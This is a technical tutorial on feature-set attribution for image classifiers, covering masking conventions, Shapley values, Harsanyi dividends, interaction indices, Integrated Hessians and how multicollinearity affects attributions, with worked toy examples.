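# Feature-Set Attribution for Image Classifiers: Interaction, Multicollinearity and Search over Feature Subsets

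## Image features, masks and the score of a feature subset

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for one input by splitting the input into parts and giving each part a number for its importance to that output. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. For these models, the parts are regions of the picture, and the numbers usually appear as a heat map laid over it. Developers use these maps to check whether the classifier relies on the object or on something beside it, such as the grass under a cow.

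A score for a single region can mislead, because the region's effect on the output may depend on which other regions are visible, and two regions may carry the same information, so that either can replace the other. Feature-set attribution therefore scores groups of regions and searches for the groups that matter together. Another motivation is that the older methods often disagree. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same ordering of features, 0 no relation). They trace much of this disagreement to choices that users of the methods rarely see, and most of those choices concern the network's output when only part of the image remains.

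### What the classifier returns

A classifier with K classes first computes K real numbers, the logits z_1, …, z_K. A higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the logits for duck, goose and boat are 4, 2 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If a region that supports only "goose" is covered, so that the goose logit drops to 0, the duck logit stays at 4 but the probability of "duck" rises to 0.94. A method that explains the probability will therefore count the region as evidence against "duck", while a method that explains the logit will give it zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this effect deliberately in *AttributionLab*. They set a classifier's weights by hand so that each logit counts the pixels of one colour, and softmax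 then makes the pixels of every other colour count negatively.

A third possible output is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) describes this as the typical choice in work that borrows from game theory. When the probability is close to 0 or 1, small changes in it produce large changes in the log-odds. For example, when p rises by 0.009, from 0.99 to 0.999, the log-odds rise by 2.3. Below, f(x) stands for whichever output a method explains, for image x and one chosen class.

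### Features and their removal

A feature is a part of the input that a method keeps or removes as a unit. The smallest possible feature is a single pixel, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. Cutting the same image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 features. A feature can also be a superpixel, which is a segment of similar neighbouring pixels whose outline follows the edges in the picture.

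Larger features take less computation, but they fix in advance which pixels are kept or removed together. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object to superpixels because the segments may not match the regions that matter, and their method gives every pixel its own score. RISE makes each mask by drawing a small random grid of kept and removed cells and enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image, rather than masking pixels independently. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid independent masking because scattered changes to single pixels can sharply change a network's output, and because an image of H by W pixels has 2^(H×W) possible masks, far too many to sample well.

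Most classifiers require a value at every pixel, so a method that removes pixels must replace them with something meant to carry no information. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found that 26 existing explanation methods all depend on some convention for doing this, and catalogued the options. Some methods set the removed pixels to zero or to a default such as grey. Others blur the region or fill it in with a generative model, which produces plausible content to fit the surroundings. Others average the classifier's output over many replacement values drawn from data.

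Covert and colleagues also require that, after features are removed, the output depend only on the features that remain. Blurring does not meet this requirement, because a blurred region still depends on its original pixels, and a large smooth object such as a mountain remains visible after blurring. A constant fill does meet it, but Sumiyasu and colleagues note that the fill may introduce a new feature, such as a grey square with sharp edges.

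Vision transformers allow a cleaner way to remove a patch. They turn each patch into a token, a vector of numbers, and exchange information between tokens through a step called attention. Masking the attention step cuts a token off from the rest, so no fill colour is needed. The choice of masking method can change how redundant two patches appear to be, and most methods produce pictures unlike any in the training data.

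### The subset score and the marginal gain

With an output and a removal convention in hand, every subset of features has a score. Let N be the set of all n features of an image and S any subset of N. The subset score is

v(S) = f(the image with the features in S kept and all others removed)

The full image has the score v(N) = f(x), and the image with every feature removed has the score v(∅). The score v(∅) need not be zero, but Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, advise choosing a fill that brings it close to zero, so that nearly all of the output can be divided among the features.

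The marginal gain of feature i at S is the change in the subset score when i joins S:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) takes the marginal gain from the study of subset selection, the problem of choosing k of n items to maximize the score of the chosen set. A feature has one marginal gain for each set it could join, so it has 2^(n−1) of them. For one patch among 196, that number has 59 digits. Any single importance value for the patch must summarize these gains or sample from them, and the common methods differ in how they do so.

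### Four scores for a single feature

Occlusion compares the full image with the image that lacks feature i:

occlusion_i = v(N) − v(N without i)

The occlusion score of feature i is the drop in the classifier's output when i is removed and all other features are kept. Occlusion uses only one of i's marginal gains, the gain from adding i to the set of all other features.

The gradient removes nothing. It is the slope of the output at the actual image:

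gradient_i = ∂f(x) / ∂x_i

Here x_i is the value of pixel i, and the gradient is the rate at which the output would change if that value changed very slightly. Some methods use the absolute value of the gradient. Computing the gradient for all pixels takes only one backward pass through the network, but it describes only the effect of very small changes to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

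Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline image x′, which plays the part of the empty image and is often plain black. The method fades the baseline into the real image along a straight line, collects the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The integrated gradients score of feature i is the change in output that the feature accounts for as all features fade in together at the same rate. In the one-variable example, with baseline 0, the average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), so it is natural to score a patch by summing the scores of its pixels. However, the scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has x_i − x′_i = 0 and scores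 zero, even if it affects the network's output.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. With features as players and s for the number of features in S, it is

φ_i = Σ over all S without i of [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

This is the average marginal gain of feature i over every order in which the features could be added to an empty image. The weight in the first bracket is the share of those orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅). Exact computation requires the score of all 2^n subsets, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. In practice, methods therefore sample orders or subsets. Integrated gradients, by comparison, need only 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

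Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the same total, but sometimes in different ways. Take f = min(x_1, x_2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x_1 is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x_1 and nothing to x_2. Raising either variable alone leaves the output at 0, so the Shapley value of each is one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

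### Insertion and deletion curves

Any of these scores ranks the features, and one can test the ranking against the network. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two curves that do this without requiring a person to mark the "right" region beforehand. The insertion curve starts from an empty image, adds features from the most to the least important, and plots the probability of the class after each addition. The deletion curve starts from the full image and removes features in the same order. A good ranking should make the insertion curve rise early and the deletion curve fall early, so it should give a large area under the first and a small area under the second.

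The insertion and deletion curves both plot v(S) for a sequence of growing or shrinking subsets, so both depend on the removal convention. In the original protocol, Petsiuk and colleagues use a different convention for each curve. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred image, because the classifier can mistake an oval region pasted onto a constant canvas for a balloon. Deletion uses a constant fill, because a good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings. The areas under the two curves therefore measure a ranking against different versions of v.

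Deletion starts near the real image, whereas insertion from a black canvas starts far from it, as *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes. Deletion favours maps that pick out a few regions sharply, and insertion favours more diffuse maps that include secondary information. The paper recommends deletion as the better test, but this favours the attribution method it proposes, which it reports leads on deletion while RISE leads on insertion. A ranking that wins on one curve should therefore be reported with its result on the other.

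### One prediction or a whole dataset

Explaining one image is related to feature selection, which means finding the features that serve a model best over an entire dataset. Axiotis and colleagues treat both tasks as a search for the subset S with the highest score and change only the score. To explain one image, they score S by the softmax output for the predicted class when only the features in S are kept. To select features for a dataset, they score S by the best fit to the true labels that a model can reach when trained on those features alone. A variant that needs less compute keeps the trained model fixed and measures how well it fits the labels with the other features masked.

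A feature can rank high as an explanation of a prediction without improving accuracy, because the network may rely on a cue that is wrong for the image at hand. Image features are also harder to rank across a dataset than tabular ones. Age means the same thing in every row of a table of patient records, but the upper left patch may hold an ear in one photograph and sky in the next. A ranking of patch positions over a dataset therefore mostly reflects where photographers place their subjects. Good formal properties don't guarantee that a score is useful for selecting features either. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the conditions that single out the Shapley value do not make it a sound guide for this purpose.

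### The five-patch example

Nobody knows in advance the correct importance of a patch to a trained network, even when the training images are specially designed. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on artificial pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label, but the network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. They therefore went on to set weights by hand. The calculations here use a much smaller classifier with known rules.

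The image has five patches, a to e, and the classifier scores one class by three rules:

- Patches a and b show the same cue, which is worth 0.6 if at least one of them is visible. The second adds nothing to the first.
- Patches c and d are worth 0.3 if both are visible, and nothing otherwise.
- Patch e is worth 0.1 whenever it is visible.

The subset score is the sum of whatever the visible patches earn. Removal works perfectly in this toy: a missing patch earns nothing and leaves no misleading trace. Five patches have 32 subsets, among them these:

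| Patches kept | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a | 0.6 |
| b | 0.6 |
| a, b | 0.6 |
| c | 0 |
| c, d | 0.3 |
| a, c, e | 0.7 |
| a, c, d | 0.9 |
| b, c, d, e | 1.0 |
| a, b, c, d, e | 1.0 |

The rules define the score for patches that are fully present or fully absent, which is enough to compute occlusion and the Shapley value. The gradient and integrated gradients also require a score for partly faded patches, which the rules do not define.

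It isn't obvious how important patch a is, even though we know everything about this classifier. Patch a on its own raises the score from 0 to 0.6, more than any other patch except its twin, but removing it from the full image leaves the score at 1.0.

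## Interaction: when a feature's effect depends on which others are present

In the five-patch example, patch a adds 0.6 to the score of an empty image and nothing to the score of an image that already shows b. This is an interaction, which means that the features' joint effect on the output is not the sum of their separate effects. Several schemes measure interactions by assigning numbers to sets of patches as well as to single patches. They all start from the same differences between subset scores, but they distribute a joint effect over the sets differently.

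### Additive and non-additive functions

A function of two variables is additive if it is the sum of one part that depends only on x_1 and another that depends only on x_2. In their survey, Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give the usual extension to a set I of features. The features in I interact in f if there are no functions f_i for which

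f(x) = Σ over i in I of f_i(x without x_i)

Each part f_i leaves out one feature of the set. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) give the example x_1x_2 + sin(x_2 + x_3 + x_4) in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. It has a pairwise interaction between x_1 and x_2 and a three-way interaction among x_2, x_3 and x_4. The variables x_1 and x_3 do not interact, because neither term contains both.

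The definition implies that when three features interact, every pair among them interacts too. If features 1 and 2 did not interact, f would be the sum of a function that doesn't depend on x_1 and a function that doesn't depend on x_2. Adding zero as the function that doesn't depend on x_3 would then show that the three features don't interact.

Statisticians faced this problem in farming experiments. According to the survey, Ronald Fisher insisted in 1926 that the only way to learn about interactions was to use factorial designs, which try all combinations of the factors, whereas many researchers thought it best to investigate one question at a time. Occlusion follows the one-at-a-time approach, since it never removes two patches together.

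### The pairwise difference

A mask turns each feature into a switch with two positions, so four subset scores are enough to test a pair on an otherwise empty image:

Δ_ij = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅)

Here v(ij) is short for the score of the set that contains i and j. Regrouping the terms as [v(ij) − v(j)] − [v(i) − v(∅)] shows what the difference measures: the marginal gain of i when j is visible, minus its marginal gain when j is not. A positive difference means synergy, since the two features together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. A negative difference means redundancy. Three logical functions serve as the basic cases:

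| Function | v(∅) | v(i) | v(j) | v(ij) | Δ_ij |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR (either is enough) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR (exactly one) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In the five-patch example, c and d form an AND worth 0.3, and a and b form an OR worth 0.6, so their differences are 0.3 and −0.6. XOR also has a negative difference, as redundant features do, but the second feature cancels the first's effect instead of repeating it. A "unicycle" score could behave like this if either of two wheels raises it and both together lower it again. Telling cancellation from repetition requires looking at the four scores as well as their difference.

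The comparison can also start from an image in which some other set T is already visible:

Δ_ij(T) = v(T ∪ ij) − v(T ∪ i) − v(T ∪ j) + v(T)

The choice of T can reverse the sign of the interaction. Suppose a classifier returns 1 for "dog" if at least two of the ears, nose and eyes are visible, and 0 otherwise. On an empty image, the ears and nose are synergistic, with a difference of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. If the eyes are already visible, either the ears or the nose is enough for the classifier to return 1, so the two are redundant, with a difference of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Whether two patches are redundant therefore depends on which other features are present, and a claim of redundancy should specify the context in which it was measured.

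### Harsanyi dividends

The Harsanyi dividend, which John Harsanyi introduced into game theory in 1963, extends the pairwise difference to sets of any size. It assigns each set the effect that is not already present in its smaller subsets. Written w(S), the dividend of a non-empty set S is

w(S) = v(S) − v(∅) − [the sum of w(T) over every smaller non-empty set T inside S]

Working upwards from the single features turns this rule into a direct formula, in which |S| is the number of features in S:

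w(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

For one feature the dividend is its marginal gain on an empty image, and for two features it is Δ_ij. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, use the same quantity under its mathematical name, the Möbius transform. The five-patch example gives:

| Set | Calculation | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 − 0 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.6 − 0 | 0.6 |
| a, b | 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 | −0.6 |
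| c, d | 0.3 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 0.3 |
| e | 0.1 − 0 | 0.1 |

All other sets, including c and d on their own, have a dividend of zero. The score of any subset is v(∅) plus the dividends of the sets inside it. When a, c and d are visible, the score is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. For the full image, it is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, apply this to trained networks. They read each dividend as an AND pattern, which contributes w(S) when all members of S are visible and nothing when any of them is masked. These contributions add up to the network's exact output on each of the 2^n masked versions of an image. This holds algebraically for any function, so it is not evidence that the network works by such patterns. The full list of dividends is also as long as the list of subset scores, so it is a useful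 explanation only if most of the dividends are close to zero.

Ren and colleagues found that between 10 and 100 patterns were enough to approximate the output of most networks in their experiments. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, observed the same across several architectures. Their image tasks used handwritten digits and a face dataset labelled for eyeglasses. They also proved that the number of patterns must be small when three conditions hold: sets above a certain size have no dividend, the average output rises as more of the image becomes visible, and the network's confidence does not fall sharply on masked images.

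These results need some caution for photographs with many patches. Computing exact dividends requires the scores of all 2^n subsets, so the image must first be cut into a few large regions. The 2021 paper also tunes the fill values for removed features to shorten the list, so the list's length partly reflects the removal convention. AND patterns describe redundancy inefficiently, since even the OR of a and b takes three dividends. If ten patches show the same cue and any one of them is enough, all 1,023 non-empty sets of those patches have non-zero dividends, with signs that alternate with set size.

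### From dividends to Shapley values

The dividends make the Shapley value easy to compute and to interpret. Take a single AND pattern S worth w(S), and add the features to an empty image in random order. The whole amount arrives when the last member of S joins, and every member is equally likely to be last, so each member receives w(S)/|S| on average. The subset score is a sum of such patterns, and marginal gains of a sum are sums of marginal gains. Therefore

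φ_i = Σ over all S that contain i of w(S) / |S|

Each set's dividend is split equally among its members, and a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. Patch a receives 0.6 for itself and half of −0.6 for its overlap with b, for a total of 0.3. Patch b also receives 0.3, c and d receive 0.15 each, and e receives 0.1, so the five values add up to 1.0, as they should. But a patch that raised the score by 0.3 in every context would have the same Shapley value as a, whose marginal gain is always either 0.6 or 0, because splitting the dividends discards the information that distinguishes the two cases.

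### Interaction indices

To keep some of that information, an interaction index gives a value to pairs, and if desired to larger sets. The Shapley interaction index averages the pairwise difference over contexts, much as the Shapley value averages the marginal gain:

I_ij = Σ over T without i and j of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δ_ij(T)

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes an equivalent procedure, which fuses i and j into one artificial player, puts all the players in random order, and computes Δ_ij at the set of players that come before the fused one. In the five-patch example, the pairwise differences are the same in every context, so the index is −0.6 for a and b, 0.3 for c and d, and zero for every other pair.

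Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the index's values, unlike Shapley values, do not add up to a fixed total, and they propose the Shapley-Taylor index, whose values do. When it covers only single features and pairs, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each feature the gain from adding it to the empty image and assigns the rest of the total to pairs, including the effects of larger sets. Tsai and colleagues reply that this neglects the effects single features have in larger sets. Their Faith-Shap index uses weighted least squares to fit a sum of single-feature and pair terms to the subset scores, and the sum must exactly match the scores of the empty and full images.

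The indices agree on pairs as long as no dividend involves more than two features. They part ways on the two simplest three-patch rules, here each worth 1:

| Rule | Value for | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three patches needed | each patch | 1/3 | 0 | −1/6 |
| | each pair | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Any two of three enough | each patch | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
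| | each pair | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the values of the Shapley interaction index add up to 2.5, although the score being explained is only 1. The Shapley-Taylor values add up to 1 but are identical for the two rules, so they don't show whether the classifier needs three parts or two. Faith-Shap gives the two rules different values, but it describes "any two of three" as three independent contributions of 1/3 with no pairwise interaction. This is because the interaction between two patches is +1 when the third is hidden and −1 when it is visible, and these cancel in the average. The dividends of this rule are +1 for each pair and −2 for the triple, and any summary that stops at pairs has to include the −2 in its lower-order terms.

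Tsai and colleagues give a case that favours their own index more clearly. Eleven players each contribute 1 and every pair subtracts 0.2, but a player alone scores zero. Faith-Shap returns about 0.95 per player and −0.19 per pair, close to the rule's 1 and −0.2, while the Shapley-Taylor index returns zero for every player and every pair. A zero from an index therefore does not establish that two patches of an image are independent. Computing the pairwise differences in at least two contexts, the nearly empty and the nearly full image, is a better check.

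### The mixed second derivative and Integrated Hessians

Subset scores treat a feature as either present or absent. If f is a smooth function of the pixel values, the counterpart of the pairwise difference is the mixed second derivative

∂²f / ∂x_i ∂x_j

which is the rate at which the slope in x_i changes as x_j changes. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, whose detector Archipelago works with the differences directly, spell out the connection: divide the pairwise difference by the sizes of the two changes, let both changes shrink, and the result approaches this derivative. When the derivative is zero everywhere, the two features do not interact.

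At a single image, though, the second derivative has the same weakness as the gradient. A network that has learned XOR is typically flat around each of the four possible inputs, so its second derivatives there are zero even though the features interact strongly. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoid this by applying integrated gradients twice. Their method, Integrated Hessians, takes its name from the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of a function, and works as follows:

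1. Compute the integrated gradients score of feature i, written φ_i(x). This score changes when the image changes, so it is itself a function of the image.
2. Explain that function with integrated gradients. Move from the baseline x′ to the image x along the line x′ + β(x − x′), with β running from 0 to 1, and at each point take the derivative of φ_i with respect to x_j.
3. Each φ_i on this line needs its own path from the baseline to the current point, with a second variable α running from 0 to 1. The method therefore evaluates the second derivatives at the images x′ + αβ(x − x′).
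4. Average over both variables and multiply by the total changes in the two features.

For two different features the result is

Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ∂x_j dα dβ

The factor α comes from the chain rule, and β appears because feature i has covered only a fraction β of its distance at that point on the outer path. When i = j, the formula has an extra term containing the first derivative. For a fixed i, the values Γ_ij sum to φ_i, and the values for all i and j sum to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a sum over a grid of points approximates the integrals, and Janizek and colleagues report that fewer than 300 points are generally enough for these totals to hold approximately.

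In Integrated Hessians, Γ_ii is called the main effect of feature i, meaning what remains of its score after subtracting its interactions with other features. This reading can mislead. Take f = x_1x_2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The function is zero unless both variables are non-zero, so it is a pure AND, and its only dividend is 1 for the pair. Integrated Hessians returns 1/4 for each of Γ_11, Γ_12, Γ_21 and Γ_22, so it assigns half of a pure interaction to the main effects.

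Networks with ReLU units raise a further difficulty. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, returns max(0, z) for an input z, so a network made of them is linear in pieces. Its second derivatives are zero inside every piece and undefined at the kinks between them. All of its interactions sit in the kinks, where the derivative does not exist, and Integrated Hessians applied directly would report none. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU, after training, by the smooth function

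SoftPlus_β(z) = log(1 + exp(βz)) / β

Here β is a fixed sharpness setting, not the path variable above. A large β keeps the smoothed network close to the original, but it concentrates the curvature in narrow bands that a coarse grid of points can miss. For a one-layer network, they prove that the number of points needed for a given error grows at most with the square of β. A small β makes the calculation easier but changes the function being explained.

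Γ_12 also depends on the function's shape between the baseline and the image. ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) and x_1x_2 have the same values when each variable is 0 or 1, so their dividends are identical. But as β grows, Γ_12 for the ReLU function approaches 0.17, compared with 0.25 for x_1x_2. Pairwise differences need no smoothing and depend only on the masked images, which is their main advantage for ReLU networks.

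The advantage of Integrated Hessians is its speed when there are many features. With 500 features and 1,000 inputs, Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a rough sampling version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours, far longer than their own method. In simulated data with known interactions, their method also found the largest ones faster than its competitors. But the simulated features were independent of one another, and the paper applies the method to text and drug responses. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so anyone using the method on images has to group pixels into patches or select candidates first.

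### Interaction depends on the output scale

The same network can show an interaction on one output and none on another. Take a classifier with two classes that turns a logit z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and two features that each add 2 to the logit whatever else is visible:

| Output | Neither | i | j | Both | Δ_ij |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, starting at 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
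| Probability | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |
| Logit, starting at −4 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.5 | +0.28 |

The two features do not interact on the logit scale, but they look redundant on the probability scale if the logit starts at 0, because the first feature closes most of the gap between the probability and 1. If the logit starts at −4, the same features look synergistic, because the first moves the probability out of the flat region near 0. A study that explains the probabilities of a confident classifier will therefore tend to find redundancy even where the features' effects on the logit are additive.

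Switching to log-odds solves this for two classes, but not completely for more. The log-odds of one class depend on the logits of all the others, combined through exponentials. Suppose "duck" has a fixed logit of 2 while "goose" and "boat" start at 0. One patch raises "goose" by 2 and another raises "boat" by 2. Neither patch affects the duck logit, so they don't interact there, but their pairwise difference in the log-odds of "duck" is 0.87.

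Researchers measure interaction on different scales. Both papers by Ren and colleagues use log-odds, Archipelago uses the class logit, and Greedy PIG uses the softmax output. The logit is better suited to studying how the network combines evidence, and the probability to studying what keeps its final answer from changing. Because the two measure different things, their results are not directly comparable.

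Some interactions remain under any increasing transformation of the output. If j has no effect on its own but has one when i is visible, no such transformation can make the two effects equal. For similar reasons, AND, OR and XOR all keep the sign of their pairwise difference, as do the pairs a, b and c, d in the five-patch example. A zero gain in one context and a clear gain in another are therefore stronger evidence of interaction than two nonzero gains of different size.

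### Why image classifiers interact

A network that only computed weighted sums would be additive in its pixels, so interactions arise at the nonlinear units. Tsang, Cheng and Liu prove that in a feedforward network, where information flows only from input to output, features can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit. Features whose paths meet only at the final weighted sum contribute to the output separately. Features that share a hidden unit usually interact, though often only weakly.

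Two ReLU units can compute AND, OR or XOR of two features, depending only on the weights that combine the units' outputs. Let s = x_i + x_j, where each variable is 1 if the feature is visible and 0 if not. Then ReLU(s − 1) computes AND, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) computes OR, and ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) computes XOR. In a convolutional network, early units each cover a small window of the image, so only later layers can combine information from distant patches.

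Max pooling, which keeps only the largest response among neighbouring positions, also creates redundancy. If two patches trigger the same detector equally strongly, the second adds nothing, as in the OR of patches a and b. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so it creates no interaction by itself.

In a vision transformer, attention gives each token a weight, and the weights sum to 1, so adding a token lowers the weights of the others. Suppose three tokens have equal attention scores. Two have the value 1, and the third is always present and has the value 0. The weighted average is 0 when neither of the first two is present, 1/2 when one is, and 2/3 when both are. The pairwise difference is 2/3 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = −1/3, although the two tokens carry separate and equally useful evidence.

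The task also encourages interaction. The survey by Tsang, Enouen and Liu gives the example of a dog's ears, nose and eyes, which together support the label "dog". Any one of these could belong to another animal, so a classifier makes fewer mistakes if it requires several, and this favours synergy. Photographs also contain redundant evidence, such as two eyes or a long stretch of the same fur, and a classifier that must recognize partly hidden animals does better if it accepts any one piece. Redundancy also occurs outside images. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most of the influential feature pairs in a random forest trained to predict house prices were substitutes for each other, and they suspect that correlation among the features is the cause.

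## Multicollinearity: when features carry the same information in the data

Dhamdhere and colleagues suspected that correlation explained their substitute pairs. Such correlation is a property of the data and exists before anyone trains a model. Multicollinearity means strong dependence among features, so that some of them predict others. Strictly, it means linear dependence, where one feature is a weighted sum of the rest. Statisticians worked out its effects for linear regression, and only some of their findings apply to a trained image classifier.

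### Collinear predictors in linear regression

A linear regression with two predictors has the form

y = β_1x_1 + β_2x_2 + noise

and least squares chooses the coefficients that fit the data best. Suppose both predictors have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation r is 0.99, and both true coefficients are 1. In almost every row x_1 and x_2 are nearly equal, so the coefficients 1.7 and 0.3 fit about as well as 1 and 1. The data pin down the sum of the coefficients but say little about how to divide it.

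The variance inflation factor measures this uncertainty. For predictor j it is

VIF_j = 1 / (1 − R_j²)

where R_j² is the share of the variance of x_j that a linear regression on the other predictors explains. The factor gives the ratio between the variance of the estimated coefficient and the variance it would have if x_j were uncorrelated with the rest. With two predictors, R² is simply r². For 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, the standard errors are roughly:

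| Correlation r | VIF | Error of β_1 | Error of β_1 + β_2 | Error of β_1 − β_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.41 |

The prediction at (1, 1), which is β_1 + β_2, stays accurate however strong the correlation, but the prediction at (1, −1), which is β_1 − β_2, is nearly useless at r = 0.99. The joint fit is therefore stable only where the predictors keep the relationship they had in the data.

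Checking predictors in pairs can miss multicollinearity. If x_1 and x_2 are independent with equal variance and x_3 is their sum, no pairwise correlation exceeds 0.71, yet regressing x_3 on the other two gives an R² of 1 and an infinite VIF. The VIF, in turn, measures only linear dependence. If x_1 is symmetric around zero and x_2 = x_1², x_1 determines x_2, but their correlation is zero.

### What carries over to a trained network

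A trained network has fixed weights, so its output v(S) on a given masked image is a definite number with no standard error, even when two patches are correlated. The variance inflation factor therefore does not measure the uncertainty of an attribution.

The uncertainty is about which network training produces. If x_1 and x_2 are equal in all training images, the functions 2x_1, x_1 + x_2 and 2x_2 fit the labels equally well. The starting weights, the order of the training images and any penalty on large weights then determine which function the network learns. For example, a penalty on the sum of squared weights favours x_1 + x_2. All three functions return 2 at the image (1, 1), but setting x_2 to zero gives 2, 1 and 0 respectively. The three networks therefore give the same output on every real image but different outputs when a feature is masked, because the training data do not constrain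 the function where x_1 and x_2 differ.

### Why parts of a photograph depend on each other

Neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface in the same light, and lens blur, resizing and compression also mix their values. As a result, a pixel's neighbours predict most of its value, and almost every pixel is close to collinear with them. *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) quotes Waldo Tobler's first law of geography for the same pattern in maps: everything is related to everything else, but near things more than distant ones.

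Distant parts of an image can also be correlated. A front wheel at the left makes a rear wheel at the right likely, and a duck's bill makes water likely because people usually photograph ducks near water. In a table of patient records, an analyst can deal with collinearity by dropping one of two correlated columns. Krell and colleagues point out that this makes no sense for gridded data, since a single cell means little on its own and removing correlated cells would destroy the spatial patterns the network is supposed to learn.

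### Dependence without interaction, and interaction without dependence

Dependence is a property of the data and interaction is a property of the function, so either can occur without the other. A classifier that adds the brightness of a car's left and right headlights computes x_1 + x_2, which has no interaction, although the two headlights are nearly always on or off together. Features can also interact without being dependent. Suppose two separate coin flips determine whether an artificial picture contains a red square and whether it contains a blue circle. A classifier that outputs 1 only when both shapes are present computes an AND, which is a pure interaction between independent features.

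In the five-patch example, patches a and b are redundant because the rule is an OR. The example has no data distribution, and the patches would still be redundant if they never appeared together in any photograph. Conversely, a network trained on photographs in which a and b always appear together may learn the OR, a sum of the two, or a rule that ignores b.

### How removal turns dependence into interaction

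Measured interactions nonetheless often reflect dependence between features, because measuring them requires a value for the removed feature and some methods take that value from the data. An example is the model f = x_1 + x_2, where the inputs are standardized normal variables with correlation r and both equal 1 in the image. One convention sets a removed feature to zero. Another replaces it with its conditional expectation, which is its average value given the remaining features. In this example, the conditional expectation of x_2 given x_1 = 1 is r.

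| Features kept | Zero baseline | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x_1 | 1 | 1 + r |
| x_2 | 1 | 1 + r |
| both | 2 | 2 |
| Δ_12 | 0 | −2r |

At r = 0.9, the conditional convention gives a redundancy of −1.8 for a purely additive function. This is correct as a measure of how the expected output changes as features become known. Once x_1 is known, most of x_2 is known too, so learning x_2 changes the expected output very little. But the −1.8 comes from the correlation in the data, and the network contributes only its two weights.

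The sign of the conditional difference also depends on the values of the two features, because the difference is −r(x_1 + x_2). At (−1, −1) it is +2r, which looks like synergy, although the features overlap as much as before. The difference is positive because each feature lowers the output, and the overlap makes the joint drop smaller than the sum of the separate drops. Interpreting a negative difference as redundancy therefore assumes that the features raise the output.

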